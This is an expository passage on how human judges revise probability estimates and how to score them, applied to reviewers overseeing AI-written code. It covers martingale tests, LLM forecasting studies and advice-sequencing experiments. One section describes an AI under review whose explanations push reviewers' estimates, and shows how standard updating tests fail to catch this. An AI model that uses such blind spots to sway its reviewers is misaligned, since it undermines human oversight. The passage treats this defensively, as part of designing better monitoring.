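The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that, unlike the rescaling exercise, doesn't require knowing how each question turned out. An ideal judge's estimates form a martingale, so on average their movement, measured as the sum of the squared changes, should equal the fall in the judge's uncertainty. The uncertainty of an estimate p is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

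For the stream 25%, 45%, 9%:

- Movement is 0.20² + 0.36² = 0.04 + 0.1296 = 0.1696.
- Uncertainty falls from 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 to 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.0819, a reduction of 0.1056.
- Excess movement is 0.1696 − 0.1056 = 0.064.

The forecaster's estimates moved more than the gain in certainty accounts for, but an ideal judge could easily have produced the same series of estimates. Suppose an ideal judge is at 25% and expects a report that is equally likely to raise the estimate to 45% or lower it to 5%, which average to 25%, as they should. Movement is 0.04 in either case. If the estimate rises, uncertainty grows by 0.06, so the excess is +0.10. If it falls, uncertainty shrinks by 0.14, so the excess is −0.10. The judge updates correctly both times, but the excess is zero only on average.

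For this reason, the test is informative only over many streams. If every stream had an excess of either +0.10 or −0.10, the average of 100 independent streams would have a standard error of 0.01, small enough to detect an average excess of about 0.02.

A little algebra makes the test easier to interpret. For a single revision from p to q, the excess is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (q − p)(1 − 2p)

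This is positive when the estimate moves from p in the direction of 50%, and negative when it moves the other way. The test therefore checks whether people predictably retreat from confident positions or predictably become more confident in them. It cannot detect a problem with a revision that starts at exactly 50%, however large, because 1 − 2p is then zero.

Atanasov and colleagues applied the test to their forecasters. They used all of the initial uncertainty as the benchmark, because none remains once a question is resolved. Average excess movement was 0.006 for people who revised in small steps, the only group close to the ideal, and 0.074 for those who took large steps. It was 0.024 for frequent revisers and 0.044 for infrequent ones.

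Poor first forecasts could explain why forecasters show excess movement, which is usually read as overreaction, even though most would have gained from larger changes. Suppose someone starts at 95% when the evidence supports 60%, and later comes down to 70%. The excess movement is large, at (−0.25) × (1 − 1.9) = 0.225, yet the forecaster should have moved further. The mistake was overconfidence in the first forecast. A company that found excess movement among its reviewers would need to check their first estimates before telling them to react less to new evidence.

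### Old judgments and larger crowds

When several people judge the same thing at different times, whoever combines their estimates must decide what to do with the older ones. Recent forecasts reflect more information, but using only those leaves a smaller crowd, in which individual errors cancel less well. *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023) examines this trade-off using a later geopolitical forecasting competition and the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters.

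A simple model illustrates the tradeoff between averaging more estimates and using only current ones. Suppose ten reviewers have each estimated the chance that a patch is sound, with independent errors of about 20 points. Two of them have seen today's test results, which justify a shift of d. Averaging those two gives an expected squared error of 0.04/2 = 0.02. Averaging all ten cuts this part of the error to 0.004, but eight of the estimates lack the shift, which adds (0.8d)². Including everyone is better if d is less than about 16 points. With 20 up-to-date reviewers out of 100, the threshold drops to 5 points. A small team should therefore keep old judgments unless the new evidence justifies a large shift, while a large team can discard them for a smaller one.

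Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025), in *Kairosis*, tested several rules on 650 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, with an average of 893 forecasts each. Two of the rules came from the survey by Himmelstein and colleagues. One keeps only the newest 20% of forecasts, and the other makes each forecast's weight decay exponentially as new ones arrive. Neither improved on the plain median of all forecasts. On the 0-to-2 Brier scale, where lower is better, the plain median and the newest 20% both scored 0.286, and exponential decay scored 0.302. The decay rule they tested puts about two-thirds of the weight on the last ten forecasts, so it makes little use of the hundreds of earlier ones.

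Their own method did better, at 0.274. It estimates when the distribution of forecasts last changed and weights each forecast by the probability that it came after that change. On a question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, opinion shifted in early August 2017. Two months later, the method gave forecasts made after the shift weights of 0.8 or more, and earlier ones less than 0.25. Age alone is a poor reason to ignore an estimate if nothing has happened since it was made.

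The Metaculus data do not identify individual forecasters, so they probably include old forecasts that the same people had since replaced. A company knows who made each estimate and can first drop any that the reviewer has since replaced. It may also know exactly when the test results arrived, in which case it would not have to infer the change from the reviewers' behaviour.

### How language models revise forecasts

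Language models can also act as judges, and researchers have begun to test whether they revise their judgments well. The results so far are mixed, partly because the studies tested different models and gave them different kinds of evidence.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) uses 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news reports to compare changes in language models' forecasts with changes in the human crowd's forecast. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. The best model matched the direction of the crowd's change (up, down or no real change) in only 35% of cases, and the models' changes were generally too small. When the researchers asked for only the direction, without a probability, the best result rose to nearly 49%, so the news evidently contained usable information that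 the models could not turn into probabilities. Adding all the earlier news made the two larger models perform worse.

The human crowd is an imperfect standard because it may have moved for reasons unrelated to the article. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the belief a model expresses at the start of its reasoning with the one it expresses at the end. It fits a line that predicts the change in belief from the starting belief. For an ideal judge, the slope is zero. If a model that starts at 80% ends at 86% on average, and one that starts at 20% ends at 14%, the slope is 12/60 = 0.2. A positive slope means that reasoning tends to strengthen the initial view, which the paper calls entrenchment. The researchers found entrenchment across many models and prompts, and forecasting was among the domains most prone to it. Where the answers were known,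 more entrenchment went with worse Brier scores.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models, by contrast, overreacted to new data. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose chemical and biological experiments in ten rounds and saw results after each round. The slope was negative and excess movement was positive at every step, which both indicate overreaction. The models' beliefs moved about three times as much on the first update as on later ones.

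The two findings are compatible if models tend to become more confident in a view when they mostly reason, but abandon it too readily when given new data. Akke and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, though no single experiment has varied both conditions on the same questions. Anyone who uses a model to monitor another AI would have to measure how it updates in that job.

Akke and colleagues also corrected a flaw in both tests. Random error in measuring a belief looks like movement, so even an ideal judge appears to overreact. Rounding estimates causes the same problem. Random errors of 5 points would add about 0.005 to measured excess movement for each revision, nearly as much as the whole excess among the tournament's small-step forecasters.

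Keeping a written provisional judgment seems to help some models. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) had models search for evidence while maintaining a probability, a summary of the evidence on each side and a list of open questions, revising all three at each step. On a 100-point accuracy index, this added 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but nothing for GPT-5.4. Murphy also tried a more explicitly Bayesian procedure, in which the model estimated how strongly each piece of evidence favoured each outcome and a formula updated the probability. This was less accurate than letting the model revise the probability itself.

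Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, delete the raw search results each time the model writes down its current judgment. On 126 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, this improved an untrained model's Brier score from 0.442 to 0.386 on the 0-to-2 scale. Training the model on the quality of its search and reasoning brought the score to 0.294, better than several much larger models but worse than the human benchmark of 0.268. Forecasts generally improved between the first written judgment and the last.

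The training did not use outcomes. Chai and colleagues had examined 150 attempts by advanced models at 30 live questions and found errors such as overstated evidence and poorly supported changes in probability. Attempts with such errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without, so an overseer who looked only at results would not have noticed the bad revisions.

### What carries over to oversight

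Tournament forecasters chose when to revise, presumably when they had noticed something or had time to think. A reviewer whose software requires a new estimate after every test run does not have that choice, so the tournament data cannot show whether the requirement helps. A company could test this by randomly assigning some patches to reviewers who update after each result and others to reviewers who answer once at the end, then comparing the final estimates.

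The evidence in AI oversight may also differ from the evidence in tournaments. Political news mostly arrives in small pieces, and Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to fields where a single event can drastically change a forecast, such as clinical trials. In software review, one failed test may justify lowering a probability from 90% to 10%, but a reviewer who had learned to favor small revisions might stop at 70%. The tournament's volunteers were also revising their own estimates, whereas a person who corrects an AI's estimate may be more like the supply-chain planners in work that Atanasov and colleagues cite. Those experts made a statistical model's forecasts worse with small adjustments and better with large ones.

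Revision habits might still help a company identify good reviewers before any outcomes are known, a use that Atanasov and colleagues propose. But the habits were informative in a tournament that didn't reward them. If a company promoted people for making frequent, small changes, reviewers could fake the habit by moving their estimates up or down a point each day.

Nobody was feeding the forecasters evidence to mislead them, so their slight underreaction to ordinary news is no reason for a reviewer to react more strongly to an explanation written by the AI under review. The usual tests of updating can also miss misleading influence. Suppose the AI's explanations reliably push a reviewer from 75% to 85%, whether or not the patch is sound. Each revision moves away from 50%, so its excess movement is 0.10 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.05, and the reviewer appears to underreact. If the explanations instead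 raise every estimate by ten points, wherever it started, the slope in the Martingale Score is zero and the reviewer appears ideal. The average signed change would reveal the push in both cases.

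## How to score judgments that can change

Once the outcome is known, a company can compare its reviewer's estimates with what happened, and not only with each other. If the reviewer has revised, there are several estimates the company could score. Picking one amounts to choosing when to lock, because later estimates can't affect the score.

Suppose a company asks its reviewer on day 1 how likely an AI-written payment module is to pass an outside security audit on day 90. The reviewer says 60%, then raises the estimate to 90% on day 61 and leaves it there. The module passes. On the 0-to-2 Brier scale, where lower is better, the 60% estimate scores 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 and the 90% estimate scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02.

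| What the company scores | When the estimate locks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Day 1 | 0.32 |
| Last report | Day 90 | 0.02 |
| Average over all days | At the end of every day | 0.22 |

The average is (60 × 0.32 + 30 × 0.02)/90, or 0.22. The scoring rule changes the reviewer's incentives. If only the first report counts, the reviewer gains nothing by reading evidence after day 1, and if only the last counts, they can enter any number until day 89 without affecting their score. Under the daily average, each day's delay in moving from 60% to 90% worsens the score by about 0.003, which gives the reviewer a small incentive to revise promptly.

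All three rules are proper here, meaning that honest reports have the best expected score, because the audit happens on day 90 whatever anyone reports. A daily average can lose this property when the event closes the question. Suppose the question is whether the module will fail within 90 days of release, and the reviewer sees a 30% chance of failure on day 30 and no risk on other days. The first 30 days make up the whole average if the module fails, because the question then closes, but only a third of it if the module survives. Errors in those days therefore count three times as much when the module fails, and the reviewer gets the best expected score by reporting 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7/3), or about 56%. Dividing the total of the daily scores by 90 in both cases, and counting the days after a failure as zero, makes 30% the best report again.

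In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) conclude that the scoring rule of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, is not proper. They also argue that Metaculus tournaments give people a reason to distort their probabilities because they pay only the top few places.

### Days without a forecast

The Good Judgment Project averaged the daily scores of each person's standing forecast. Atanasov and colleagues explain that, for the days before a person's first forecast, the organisers used the average score of participants in the same experimental group who had made a forecast. Anyone who skipped a question received the group's average for the whole question. The organisers wanted people to attempt the questions on which they expected to beat the average, and to revise their forecasts whenever they could improve them.

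How the empty days are filled matters a great deal. Suppose a colleague of the reviewer enters no forecast on the audit for 60 days and then enters 90%, while the other forecasters average 0.30 over those days.

| Treatment of empty days | Reviewer (60%, then 90%) | Colleague (silent, then 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Fill in the group's average score | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Score them as a 50% forecast | 0.22 | 0.34 |

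Leaving out the days before the colleague answered gives them a nearly perfect score for answering only the easy part of the question. Filling in the group's average for those days removes most of that advantage, but the colleague still finishes slightly ahead of someone who gave a sensible early estimate, because they get credit for the group's early work. Scoring against a group also gives forecasters a reason to sabotage it. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who opens puppet accounts and enters bad forecasts to make their own look better.

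Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, list 22 forecasting studies, 19 of which left empty days out. They recommend scoring an empty day as a 50% forecast and also giving later days more weight. In their preferred version, the weight rises in a straight line:

S = Σₜ t·Bₜ / Σₜ t

where Bₜ is the Brier score on day t. The reviewer then gets 0.15 and the silent colleague 0.23. The argument for the weights is that questions usually get easier as information accumulates, so a late mistake is stronger evidence of poor judgment than an early one.

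The weights can change which reviewer scores better. Another reviewer might have the opposite history, saying 90% for 60 days and then dropping to 60%. This reviewer has the better plain daily average (0.12 against 0.22) but the worse time-weighted score (0.19 against 0.15). Schuler and colleagues would attribute the early 90% to luck, since the reviewer abandoned it when more was known. That is reasonable for rating skill. But if the company had to choose a payment system on day 10, the early 90% was the more useful estimate, and a score meant to measure usefulness should put its weight on that day.

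A similar disagreement arises over Good Judgment Open, which compares each person with the median forecaster on the days when they had a forecast, then divides by the number of days the question was open. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives the example of a two-day question about an event that happens. Someone who says 25% on both days gets a penalty of 0.5, while someone who says 25% only on the second day gets 0.25. The paper objects that the first day was harder, so the early forecaster deserves the better rank. That seems right for measuring skill, but anyone who acted on the estimates each day would have suffered from the early forecaster's mistake for twice as long.

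The evidence for the time-weighted score is mixed. Schuler and colleagues simulated tournaments with 200 forecasters and ten 90-day questions, and checked how closely each score tracked the ability they had assigned to the forecasters. Every score that accounted for timing did better than the one that left out empty days. But the simulation assumed that more able forecasters delay less. When the researchers removed the links between ability, delay and the other traits, the time-weighted scores lost their advantage.

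They also rescored 9,694 Good Judgment Project forecasters on 498 questions. Training and teamwork were associated with better scores when empty days were left out, but not detectably under any rule that counted them. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from when people forecast. However, the researchers used very wide intervals to allow for their many comparisons, so they could have missed a small gain. The extra weight on later days made little difference in these data, as a flat average that scored empty days as 50% forecasts gave almost the same picture of who was better. This suggests that a company should decide how to treat missing estimates before it chooses weights.

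### Correcting for when people forecast

Another approach is to let people forecast when they like and adjust for timing afterwards. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, fitted a model in which

accuracy = average + skill of the forecaster + easiness of the question + slope × log(time left) + error

with a separate slope for each question. The forecaster's skill is what remains after the model has allowed for the question and the date. Suppose forecasts on a question typically score 0.40 when 60 days remain and 0.10 when five remain. A reviewer who scores 0.30 at 60 days has beaten the norm, while one who scores 0.12 at five days has fallen short of it, even though 0.12 is the better raw score.

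The researchers tested this on volunteers in a later geopolitical tournament. They estimated skill from the first 80 questions to resolve and predicted accuracy on the remaining 108. Their model explained 34% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters when the skill measure ignored timing, and 41% with the timing correction. A more elaborate method from educational testing, which also lets questions differ in how sharply they separate strong forecasters from weak ones, raised the figure to 57%. All three versions also used test results, activity and demographic information.

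The elaborate method did less well in a stricter check on held-out questions, where it did not differ reliably from the simpler correction. Both beat the uncorrected measure, which ignored timing. An unweighted crowd's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.271. Weighting them by the skill estimates lowered the score to 0.251 with the uncorrected measure, 0.240 with the simple correction and 0.238 with the elaborate one. So the simple correction is probably enough for most purposes.

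The date only approximates what the forecaster knew. A company whose software logs which evidence each reviewer has opened could adjust for that evidence directly.

### Scoring one prediction and ignoring the rest

These corrections assume that people report what they believe. Someone whose job depends on the rating may instead report whatever makes them look skilled. *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) works out the best rule for an employer facing a forecaster with this motive.

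In their basic model, a forecaster is equally likely to be good or poor, and knows which. In each period the forecaster privately receives a signal that points towards one of two outcomes, and reports it, truthfully or not. A good forecaster's signals are right more often. After the outcome, the employer decides whether to hire the forecaster, using a rule it announced and committed to at the start. The employer wants to hire only good forecasters, and every forecaster wants to be hired.

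Under the best rule that involves no randomness, the employer picks one date, asks for a prediction on that date, and hires the forecaster if the prediction comes true. The employer ignores everything the forecaster reports later.

To see why the date matters, suppose a good forecaster's signals are right 80% of the time, a poor forecaster's are right 60% of the time, and the outcome reveals the truth exactly. Each forecaster predicts whatever most of their signals so far have indicated.

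| Signals received | Good forecaster is right | Poor forecaster is right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The employer should ask after five signals. Before then, the good forecaster hasn't had time to learn much more than the poor one. Waiting longer also makes the two harder to tell apart, because enough weak signals eventually reveal the truth to anyone. Deb and colleagues compare this to choosing the time limit for a hard true-or-false exam question, where everyone guesses if the limit is too short and everyone gets it right if it is too long.

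The employer should not also use the later reports, for the less obvious reason that a hire-or-reject decision gives the employer very little to offer. If some final report got the forecaster hired under both outcomes, every forecaster would send it. So a final report can help the employer choose only if it gets the forecaster hired under one outcome and rejected under the other, which makes it a bet on the outcome. The forecaster will always bet on the likelier side, using everything they know by then. Asking for a percentage doesn't help. If the employer hired anyone whose Brier score was below 0.1, a forecaster who believed the probability was 60% would report 80%.

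The employer must collect the prediction on the chosen date. If forecasters report only after receiving all their signals, nothing can make them set the later ones aside, and the best available rule scores a fully informed prediction. But the employer does not need to commit to ignoring their other reports. If forecasters expect the employer to ignore those reports, they have no reason to put information into them, so the employer has no reason to read them.

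The benefit is modest. If the company asks after five signals, 58% of the forecasters it hires under this rule are good, compared with 50% of all applicants. Asking after one signal or nine would still give 57%. A company would learn far more by asking more questions than by perfecting the timing. A forecaster who answered ten independent questions correctly, each after five signals, would have a 96% chance of being good.

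The result holds for many kinds of signals and many levels of skill, but several of its assumptions matter for oversight:

- **The outcome has only two possible values.** With three, a staged rule can be better. In one of the paper's examples, the employer does best by making the forecaster rule out one outcome early and choose between the other two later.
- **The employer cannot randomise.** With three signals at 80% and 60%, the employer could let forecasters answer after two, or wait for the third and have only a five-in-six chance of being hired if right. Forecasters whose first two signals agree answer at once, and good ones are more often in that position. This raises the gap only from 0.248 to 0.253.
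- **No money changes hands.** An employer who could fine people might offer a job together with a bet on the first signal that pays $1,000 if it is right and takes $4,000 if it is wrong. A good forecaster breaks even on average and a poor one loses $1,000. With large enough stakes only good forecasters would apply, provided that they could bear the risk.
- **The employer wants only to rate the forecaster.** The reports have no other use in the model.

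The last assumption is false in most oversight. A company that ignored its reviewer after the scored date might merge a patch the reviewer no longer trusted. The company can avoid this by scoring one estimate and acting on the latest one, but then the score gives the reviewer no reason to keep the later estimate accurate.

### Looking consistent

The same model shows why a judge might refuse to revise even when the evidence calls for it. Suppose each forecaster gets three signals, each again right 80% of the time for a good forecaster and 60% for a poor one. If the employer could see the signals directly, it would do best to hire only when all three matched the outcome. All three match for 51% of good forecasters and 22% of poor ones, a gap of about 30 percentage points.

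But the employer can't see the signals, so a forecaster who knows that the rule requires three matching reports will repeat the first signal three times, regardless of the later ones. The rule then hires 80% of good forecasters and 60% of poor ones. The gap falls to 0.20, below the 0.25 that the employer could get from one prediction at the end. Consistency was a sign of skill until the employer rewarded it. The employer also loses information, because a good forecaster who repeats the first signal is right 80% of the time instead of 90%.

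A manager applies a similar rule informally when they see a reviewer's estimate drop from 80% to 30% and conclude that the 80% was careless. The reviewer can protect their reputation next time by staying at 80%. One remedy is to announce in advance which estimate will count and to keep the others from whoever decides on promotions.

That would not help if the reviewer had some other reason for not revising. Atanasov and colleagues mention several from the psychological literature: people stick to a first impression after learning that it was wrong, look for information that agrees with them, or consider their estimate good enough. A company could test for the reputational motive by showing managers every revision in some randomly chosen cases and none in the others. If reviewers revised more when managers couldn't see the changes, reputation would be part of the explanation.

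Economic forecasters provide some indirect evidence. Deb and colleagues cite a survey of the field reporting that forecasters often seem to give anonymous surveys the same numbers they have prepared for publication. Deb and colleagues read this as a sign that people answer truthfully when they have no reason to lie. It could also mean that forecasters shade their public numbers and then copy them into the anonymous surveys to save time.

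### Finding out how much a judge expects to learn

A company may want to know how much its reviewer expects pending evidence to change their judgment. Two reviewers can both give a probability of 70% before the tests, even though one expects the results to settle the question and the other expects them to change nothing. The first reviewer has a much better reason to wait for the results.

Asking a reviewer to predict their own afternoon estimate, then scoring both the prediction and the estimate, gives them a new motive to look consistent. Suppose the reviewer predicted 75% in the morning and believes 85% in the afternoon. If the company adds the Brier score of the afternoon estimate to an equally weighted penalty for missing the prediction, the best report is 80%, halfway between the two. A small move from the honest report toward the prediction barely worsens the expected Brier score but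 clearly reduces the penalty.

Chambers and Lambert (2018), in *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, found a way round this, using choices between menus. In their example, a person is about to take a pass-or-fail test and must choose between two offers:

- $6 for sure.
- The right to choose, after taking the test but before seeing the result, between a bet that pays $10 for a pass and one that pays $10 for a fail.

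Two people might both put their chance of passing at 50%. One expects to have no better idea afterwards, so they value the right to choose later at $5 and take the $6 instead. The other expects to know for certain how it went, so they value that right at $10 and keep it. Under an ordinary scoring rule, both would report 50%. Someone who expected to end up at either 80% or 20% would value the later choice at $8, so an experimenter who varied the sure amount could measure how much each person expected to learn.

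The general method varies the later choice as well. The person can take an amount A now, or wait and then choose between an amount B for sure and $1 if the event happens. If P is the probability they will assign to the event at that point, waiting is worth E[max(B, P)], the expected value of the larger of B and P.

The reviewer in the earlier example is at 70% and expects the tests to move the estimate to 87.5% with probability 0.72 or to 25% with probability 0.28. When B is zero, waiting is worth E[P], or $0.70, which matches the present belief. When B is $0.50, waiting is worth 0.72 × 0.875 + 0.28 × 0.50 = $0.77, because the reviewer could take the sure amount after a failed test. For another reviewer at 70% who expects to learn nothing, waiting is worth $0.70 in both cases. If B is $0.50 and both are offered $0.74 now, the first would wait and the second would accept. Answers for every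 value of B would show every later estimate a reviewer expects and how likely each one is.

Nobody has to make all these choices. The person states once how likely they think each later estimate is, then reports the actual estimate when they reach it. The experimenter reveals randomly drawn values of A and B only after both reports, and then makes the choices that the stated beliefs imply. A false report can only lead the experimenter to choose wrongly for the person, so the person does best by being honest at both stages. Unlike in the naive method, the best afternoon report does not depend on what the person said in the morning.

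It is doubtful that working reviewers could follow such a scheme. Chambers and Lambert point out that people need not do the calculations themselves, and that an experimenter can simplify the question with sliders or a short list of probability ranges. They also show that if the stated cumulative probabilities are never off by more than 0.1, the expected loss is at most half a cent on a $1 prize. But a bored reviewer who enters something roughly plausible therefore loses almost nothing. Reviewers must also understand or trust the scheme and, in the simple version, care about average winnings and not about risk. Those worried about a promotion will have concerns other than such small winnings.

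The scheme seems better suited to experiments, where it could help show whether a judge revised badly because they misread the evidence or because they had misjudged beforehand how informative it would be. For everyday use, a company could ask reviewers, without any payment, "How likely is it that the tests will change your verdict?" and compare their answers with how often their verdicts did change. Reviewers who say 10% but change their verdict 40% of the time are locking too early if they skip the tests because of that 10% estimate.

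### When no outcome arrives

Some judgments can never be checked against an outcome. A company may never learn whether an AI's summary of a thousand documents left out something important, or whether a design it rejected would have worked. In the model of Deb and colleagues, an employer with no outcome to check cannot tell a good strategic forecaster from a poor one, because the poor one can send any series of reports that the good one can. Analyzing the reviewer's own estimates cannot solve this problem, so the company needs an independent standard to compare them with.

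Testing reviewers on planted cases with known answers, such as patches containing a fault that engineers inserted, is probably better than testing their general aptitude. Himmelstein and colleagues found that intelligence, thinking style, political knowledge, confidence in that knowledge and demographic information together explained only 14% of the differences between forecasters, and that past performance became the better predictor once about 20 questions had resolved. Planted faults are useful only if reviewers cannot tell that they were planted and if they resemble the AI's own mistakes.

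A company can also pick a small share of judgments at random, say 5%, investigate them thoroughly to establish the outcomes, and score only those. Honest reporting is still the reviewer's best policy, because any estimate might be scored. The reviewer must have no influence over the selection. If the company scores only approved patches, a reviewer whose estimate is 76% has an expected Brier score of 0.36 if they approve, but can avoid being scored by rejecting. The sample therefore has to include rejected patches, which engineers could run in a test environment.

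When even an investigation would not settle a question, other people's judgments may have to serve as the standard. Chambers and Lambert note a family of methods that compare reports across individuals and need no observable outcome, but these methods assume some form of consensus among the individuals. That assumption is risky if all the reviewers have read the same persuasive explanation from the AI, because they may all make the same mistake. A panel that works from the raw evidence and has not seen the explanation or the reviewer's estimate would be a better standard. Even so, a reviewer scored by squared distance from the panel does best by predicting the panel's estimate, so if the panel's estimates run ten points too high, the reviewer will learn to estimate ten points too high as well.

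## Asking for a judgment before showing the AI's advice

A company can learn what its reviewer thinks independently of the AI by asking for their judgment before showing them the AI's answer. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this also improves the final decision. Most of them compare two designs.

In one-step advice, the judge sees the case and the AI's answer together, then gives a single answer. In two-step advice, the judge answers from the case alone, then sees the AI's answer and can revise their own once.

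Under either design, the judge has seen the same evidence by the end. An ideal judge would give the same final answer, because Bayes' rule gives the same probability whatever order the evidence comes in. If people's final answers differ systematically between the designs, the cause is how they handle the evidence.

### Radiologists who answered first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of one-step and two-step advice with professionals as the judges. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and said which of 33 possible findings each image showed. An AI tool gave its confidence in every finding and red-flagged those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists had one-step advice and eight had two-step advice. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a separate group of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it.

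By that standard the AI was right on 94% of findings. A tool that never flagged anything would have done almost as well, at 93%, because only 7% of the findings were present.

The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for the others. They reported 65% of the findings that the AI flagged, compared with 71% for the others, and nearly all of that gap came from findings that needed no urgent care. They agreed with the AI less often both when it was right and when it was wrong. The table shows the accuracy of final answers on the findings that experts seldom dispute, where the standard of truth is most reliable.

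| | Advice with the case | Advice after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Across all findings, accuracy was 91% with one-step advice and 90% with two-step advice, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment. The 66% in the table has a standard error of four points, so the gap in that row is also uncertain. Answering first did not slow the radiologists down, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

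The two-step group revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. They effectively worked without advice, and they did about as well as the group that saw it from the start.

### Better first answers, and what happens to them

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports a more encouraging result. Physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses with no AI advice, with advice alongside the clinical information, or with advice after an initial diagnosis. Those who diagnosed before seeing the advice had the best accuracy and calibration, and those without advice had the worst. The physicians who diagnosed first also studied the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning, were better at telling right advice from wrong, and gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

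That is better than a general reluctance to agree with the AI. One possible reason is that the physicians could check the AI's reasoning against the patient's details, whereas the radiologists had no way to check a confidence of 62%.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a rationale for it. Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation helped mainly when the recommendation was wrong. Trainees who saw a wrong recommendation before answering did worse than a group with no AI.

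People who judge correctly before seeing an AI's advice may still switch to a wrong answer after seeing it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements. A fictitious AI system assessed the first two defendants correctly and the third wrongly. On the third case, 66% of those who had not yet seen the AI's assessment judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. But when the group that judged first then had to confirm or modify the AI's wrong assessment, only 43% were correct. In the other group, 34% were correct at the same step, and the difference could be due to chance.

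Few people adopted the AI's wrong verdict outright. Of the 74 who judged first, 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, 32 gave the correct assessment, and 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, which the witness statements did not support. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. First judgments were again more accurate without the AI, but once the AI's wrong assessments of three cases were on screen, about 30% of each group got all three right. A design that forbids revision, such as the one tested in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), would have kept the better first answers.

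These participants were laypeople with no stake in the verdicts, and people who do such work every day may defer more to the AI. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagree only 3.2% of the time with the algorithm they use to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending.

### How far advice moves an estimate

When answers are numbers, researchers can measure the influence of advice as well as count agreements. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

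weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates the share of tumour cells in a tissue image at 40%, the AI estimates 60%, and the pathologist then settles on 50%. The weight of advice is 10/20 = 0.5. It would have been 0 if the pathologist had stayed at 40%, 1 if they had adopted the AI's 60%, and −0.25 if they had moved away from the advice to 35%.

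Averaging one's own estimate with the advice works best when the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, so a weight of 0.5 on the advice is a common benchmark. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. But the right weight depends on which estimate is more accurate. If the errors are independent and unbiased, the right weight on the advice is the variance of the judge's error divided by the sum of the two variances. For a pathologist who is typically off by 20 points and an AI that is off by 10, this gives 400/500 = 0.8, so a pathologist who moved halfway would rely on the AI too little. With the accuracies reversed, the right weight would be 0.2, and moving halfway would be far too much.

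An average weight can also mislead, since it is 0.5 both when every judge moves halfway toward the advice and when half the judges ignore it and the other half copy it. If judges see the advice before they give an estimate, there is no first estimate from which to calculate a weight.

Rosbach and colleagues avoided the last problem by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate tumour cells in 20 images without help, then asking them again two weeks later while showing them the AI's estimate. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

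With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. A modified weight of advice, which ranges from 0 to 1, averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

The yes-or-no decision did not improve in the same way. One DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of 560 cases (about 7%), experts followed wrong advice and moved from the correct side to the wrong one. In 29 cases, they followed right advice and moved from the wrong side to the correct one. Half of the 38 harmful changes came with the countdown, and those estimates were off by an average of 28 points, compared with 19 for the half without it.

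Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with the AI, but no group repeated the task without advice to show how many. The modified measure adds to this problem by counting any change as reliance, even a change away from the advice. In the example above, moving from 40% to 35% when the advice was 60% would score about 0.17 instead of −0.25. The experiment also had no two-step condition, so it measures how much experts rely on advice they see from the start, not the effect of asking for their judgment first.

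### Advice on request or after a disagreement

Software can also show the AI's answer only when the judge asks for it, or only when it differs from the judge's own. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested both arrangements in three experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of pairs. Neither arrangement reliably changed overall accuracy compared with showing the advice immediately.

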